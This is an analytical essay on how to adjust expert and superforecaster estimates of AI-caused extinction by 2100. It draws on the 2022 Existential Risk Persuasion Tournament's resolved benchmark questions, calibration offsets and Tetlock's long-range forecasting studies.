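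## AI risk estimates in the 2022 existential-risk tournament

The dated claims of AI company leaders eventually resolve, even when they are loosely worded, but a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is harder to score. Any check before the deadline will find that extinction has not happened, because if it had, hardly anyone would be left to check. If the outcome is scored as zero, every forecast above zero has a positive error, so a record of such forecasts would show a bias towards pessimism even if every probability were right.

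Forecasts of many similar risks would avoid this problem, because some of the events would happen. But if a source's forecast is 3 percent and the true rate is 1 percent, the break-even point is 0.0099/0.0004, or about 25 independent outcomes, and human extinction provides only one. The offset used to correct an estimate of extinction risk therefore has to come from other questions. A tournament held in 2022 is a natural source, because the same people forecast both extinction by 2100 and events due within three years.

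### The tournament and its risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes four stages, in which participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to pay for accuracy, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

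The table takes its total risk estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its AI risk estimates from the institute's later post on AI. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10 percent of humanity, and extinction includes a fall in population below 5,000.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
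| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates.

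The experts may not represent their fields. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement noted that, according to the full report, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3 percent figure is therefore the median among specialists who chose to join and stayed.

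### Errors on the questions that resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. The MATH benchmark consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

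| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the probabilities each group gave to at least as much progress as occurred, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50 percent over many unrelated questions. Both groups averaged well below that, especially the superforecasters. But the four questions were closely related, because the same advances in language models helped with all of them. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

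In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Applying the same offset to all forecasts of technological progress would have improved accuracy in one field and reduced it in the other.

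Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's, but they did not beat the trend rule either.

### Whether accurate forecasters saw more risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate short-term forecasters had given consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the others, a user of the forecasts could have moved everyone's estimates towards theirs.

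Accuracy may still be relevant despite this result. With at most 169 people, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily go undetected, and scores based on 38 questions are noisy, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero. But the result gives no reason to prefer either the 3 percent or the 0.38 percent estimate.

A longer record supports the same conclusion. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against events up to 2022. In 1997, thirty-four people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

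| Period from 1997 | Specialists in nuclear proliferation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists had also been better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. But their estimates for periods that haven't ended yet were almost the same as everyone else's, so their better record gives no reason to adjust the group's forecast.

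The specialists' good scores on nuclear war also depend on a single outcome, and may reflect luck or good judgement. No nuclear war occurred, so whoever gave the lowest probability scored best. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Weighting forecasters by their record on rare disasters favours those who give the lowest probabilities until a disaster happens.

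### Raising the estimates because AI progressed faster

The tournament's benchmark errors suggest that participants underestimated AI progress, and they may also have underestimated AI's dangers. A crude correction would multiply each group's odds of extinction by the factor that would have raised its average in the benchmark table to 50 percent. That factor is 3.1 for the experts, which would raise their estimate from 3 percent to 8.7 percent, and 9.3 for the superforecasters, which would raise theirs from 0.38 percent to 3.4 percent.

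Benchmarks measure ability, however, while the risk of extinction also depends on what AI systems do with their abilities and how well people control them. The participants' own answers show how much difference faster progress would make to their estimates. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. (The starting values differ from those above because only some participants answered.)

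Even complete certainty about AGI by 2070 would therefore multiply the superforecasters' estimate by only about 4.4, less than half the borrowed factor. Hadshar's post gives the probability of AGI by 2070 as 13 percent for superforecasters and 20 percent for AI experts. A more modest correction that raises both to 50 percent would lift their extinction estimates to roughly 0.6 and 3.5 percent, respectively. This calculation is approximate because it treats medians as if they came from one person, but it suggests that slow timelines explain a small part of the disagreement.

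Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If people with very different risk estimates made similar benchmark forecasts, we can't use the benchmark errors to tell which of them was right about the risk.

The offset may also be out of date. In 2022, the median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among the nine AI experts who answered. By spring 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did, although the definition had changed. The institute also found that, over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. An offset based on the 2022 errors could fit the 2022 risk estimates but overcorrect new ones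 from the same people.

### Lowering the estimates because experts are pessimistic

Bright Line Watch's political scientists were pessimistic, with forecasts averaging 45 percent for events that happened 22 percent of the time, which is a reason to correct estimates downward. Subtracting a flat 23 points would make a 3 percent estimate negative, so the correction has to use log odds.

1. The log odds of 45 percent are −0.20 and those of 22 percent are −1.27, so the shift is −1.07.
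2. The log odds of 3 percent are −3.48. Adding the shift gives −4.54.
3. Converting back gives a probability of about 1.1 percent.

The political scientists' lowest forecasts were less biased. They gave 5 percent to events that happened 3 percent of the time, so the correction is a shift of −0.53 in log-odds. This shift lowers the 3 percent forecast for extinction to 1.8 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent falls to 0.13 percent with the earlier shift and 0.22 percent with this one.

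The smaller shift looks more suitable because it is based on low probabilities, but the evidence for it is weak. Only one event with a median forecast below 50 percent happened. For every other event that happened, any forecast below 10 percent came from someone who disagreed sharply with the majority. The 3 percent rate is therefore of little use for judging events that a whole panel considers very unlikely.

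The tournament figures are medians, and Bright Line Watch corrects medians with a separate, steeper curve. The logistic approximation to that curve, extended down to a 3 percent forecast, gives 0.04 percent, about a fortieth of the 1.8 percent from the low-end shift. Both corrections come from the same 69 events. With so few outcomes at the low end, the result depends mainly on the curve shape the user assumes.

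Little mentions the tournament as a sign that experts elsewhere are also pessimistic, since the experts in it saw more danger than the superforecasters did. But the superforecasters may have been wrong, and their forecasts of AI progress were less accurate than the experts'.

### Why a measured bias may not transfer

Tetlock and colleagues provide a rare direct test of whether a bias carries over from one subject to another. Their participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but underestimated changes to national borders, including secessions. Many of the same people answered both sets of questions in 1997, using the same scale. Lowering the border forecasts to correct for the nuclear-weapons bias would have made the underestimate worse. The study was small, and the border bias was statistically significant only for five-year forecasts, but its results do not support a general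 correction for pessimism.

Expertise in a subject also did not consistently improve accuracy. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than non-specialists on their own subject, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage on theirs.

The bias can also change with the length of the forecast, so someone who overestimates a danger over two years could underestimate it over 78. A constant risk that reaches 10 percent in five years reaches 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, in 25. Most participants who gave at least 10 percent for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk would imply.

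Very low probabilities are hard to measure. Participants in the 1988 and 1997 surveys could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The 2022 organisers also surveyed the public, and a reader of the institute's announcement noted that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect. But even a small fraction of it would be larger than the corrections above.

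Applying the democracy offset to AI risk assumes that AI specialists' errors about an unprecedented event over most of a century match political scientists' errors about the next year or two of US politics. The benchmark offset comes from the same people whose risk estimates are being corrected, but applying it assumes that their errors about test scores carry over to their estimates of danger. Nobody has tested either assumption, and the outcomes needed to test them don't exist.

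### Interests that push estimates up or down

People who study AI risk may gain funding and attention if the risk looks high, while companies that sell AI may gain customers and lighter regulation if it looks low. Forecasters with reputations to protect also have a reason to give low estimates, because a low forecast of a rare event nearly always scores well.

A forecaster's motive suggests the direction of their bias but not its size, and the suggested direction can be wrong. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that make their subject important, but the proliferation specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by less than the other participants did.

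Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that a company will hide bad news. In a survey about AI in 2025, the median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, but may also have overestimated OpenAI's incentive to play down the danger. They underestimated this specific risk even though three quarters of them put the overall chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10 percent.

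Neither kind of interest justifies a fixed offset without measured errors. A user who adjusts for alarmism by some factor should adjust for complacency by the same factor.

### Reporting a range

When no single offset is defensible, a user can report the uncorrected estimate alongside the results of several plausible offsets. Dividing and multiplying the odds by 3 treats both directions equally and roughly covers the experts' benchmark factor and the average democracy shift.

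| Source | Odds divided by 3 | Uncorrected | Odds multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 1.0% | 3% | 8.5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.13% | 0.38% | 1.1% |

These ranges show whether a decision depends on the correction. They are not confidence intervals, because nobody knows how likely the true risk is to lie inside them. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk of extinction from AI exceeds 0.5 percent. Someone who trusts the experts should take it whichever offset is right. For someone who trusts the superforecasters, the decision depends on the offset, so better evidence about the superforecasters' bias would be valuable.

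Some decisions may not depend on which group is right. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the eightfold gap between their estimates. But when it asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk in their final answers.

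### Scoring events that come sooner

Earlier events can provide evidence about long-range estimates if the two groups assign them different probabilities. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent. A user who starts out trusting the groups equally should place 90 percent of their trust in the experts if Bostrom does affirm it. If he doesn't, the experts' share should fall only to 48 percent, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

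That question tests beliefs about the speed of progress, which is not the main source of the disagreement about extinction. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The participants searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Such questions are hard to find because an outcome that both sides consider equally likely is not evidence for either view, and in the 2022 tournament the people most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 short-run indicators.

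Forecasts of smaller harms may be more informative than benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked about a smaller-scale AI harm event and financial losses from cybercrime, as well as a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity. If enough of the questions about smaller harms resolve, the results could show whether a group overestimates or underestimates harm from AI. Using that bias to correct extinction forecasts would still require assuming that it carries over to a different kind of question, but smaller AI harms are more similar to extinction than US politics is.

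### Predicting other people's answers

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Asking forecasters to predict other groups' answers gives feedback almost immediately. If someone expects the superforecasters' median to be 2 percent and it turns out to be 0.38 percent, the error is known as soon as the survey closes.

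In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. This measured error could justify correcting someone's estimate if it relies partly on a belief that most others agree.

The superforecasters' greater accuracy at predicting others' estimates doesn't justify lowering everyone's estimate, because knowing what people think is different from knowing what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have known one another's views. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. People also tend to assume that others think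 as they do, so those with estimates close to the median will score well even if the median is badly wrong. When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can first check whether people who predicted others' answers well in 2022 also forecast events well.
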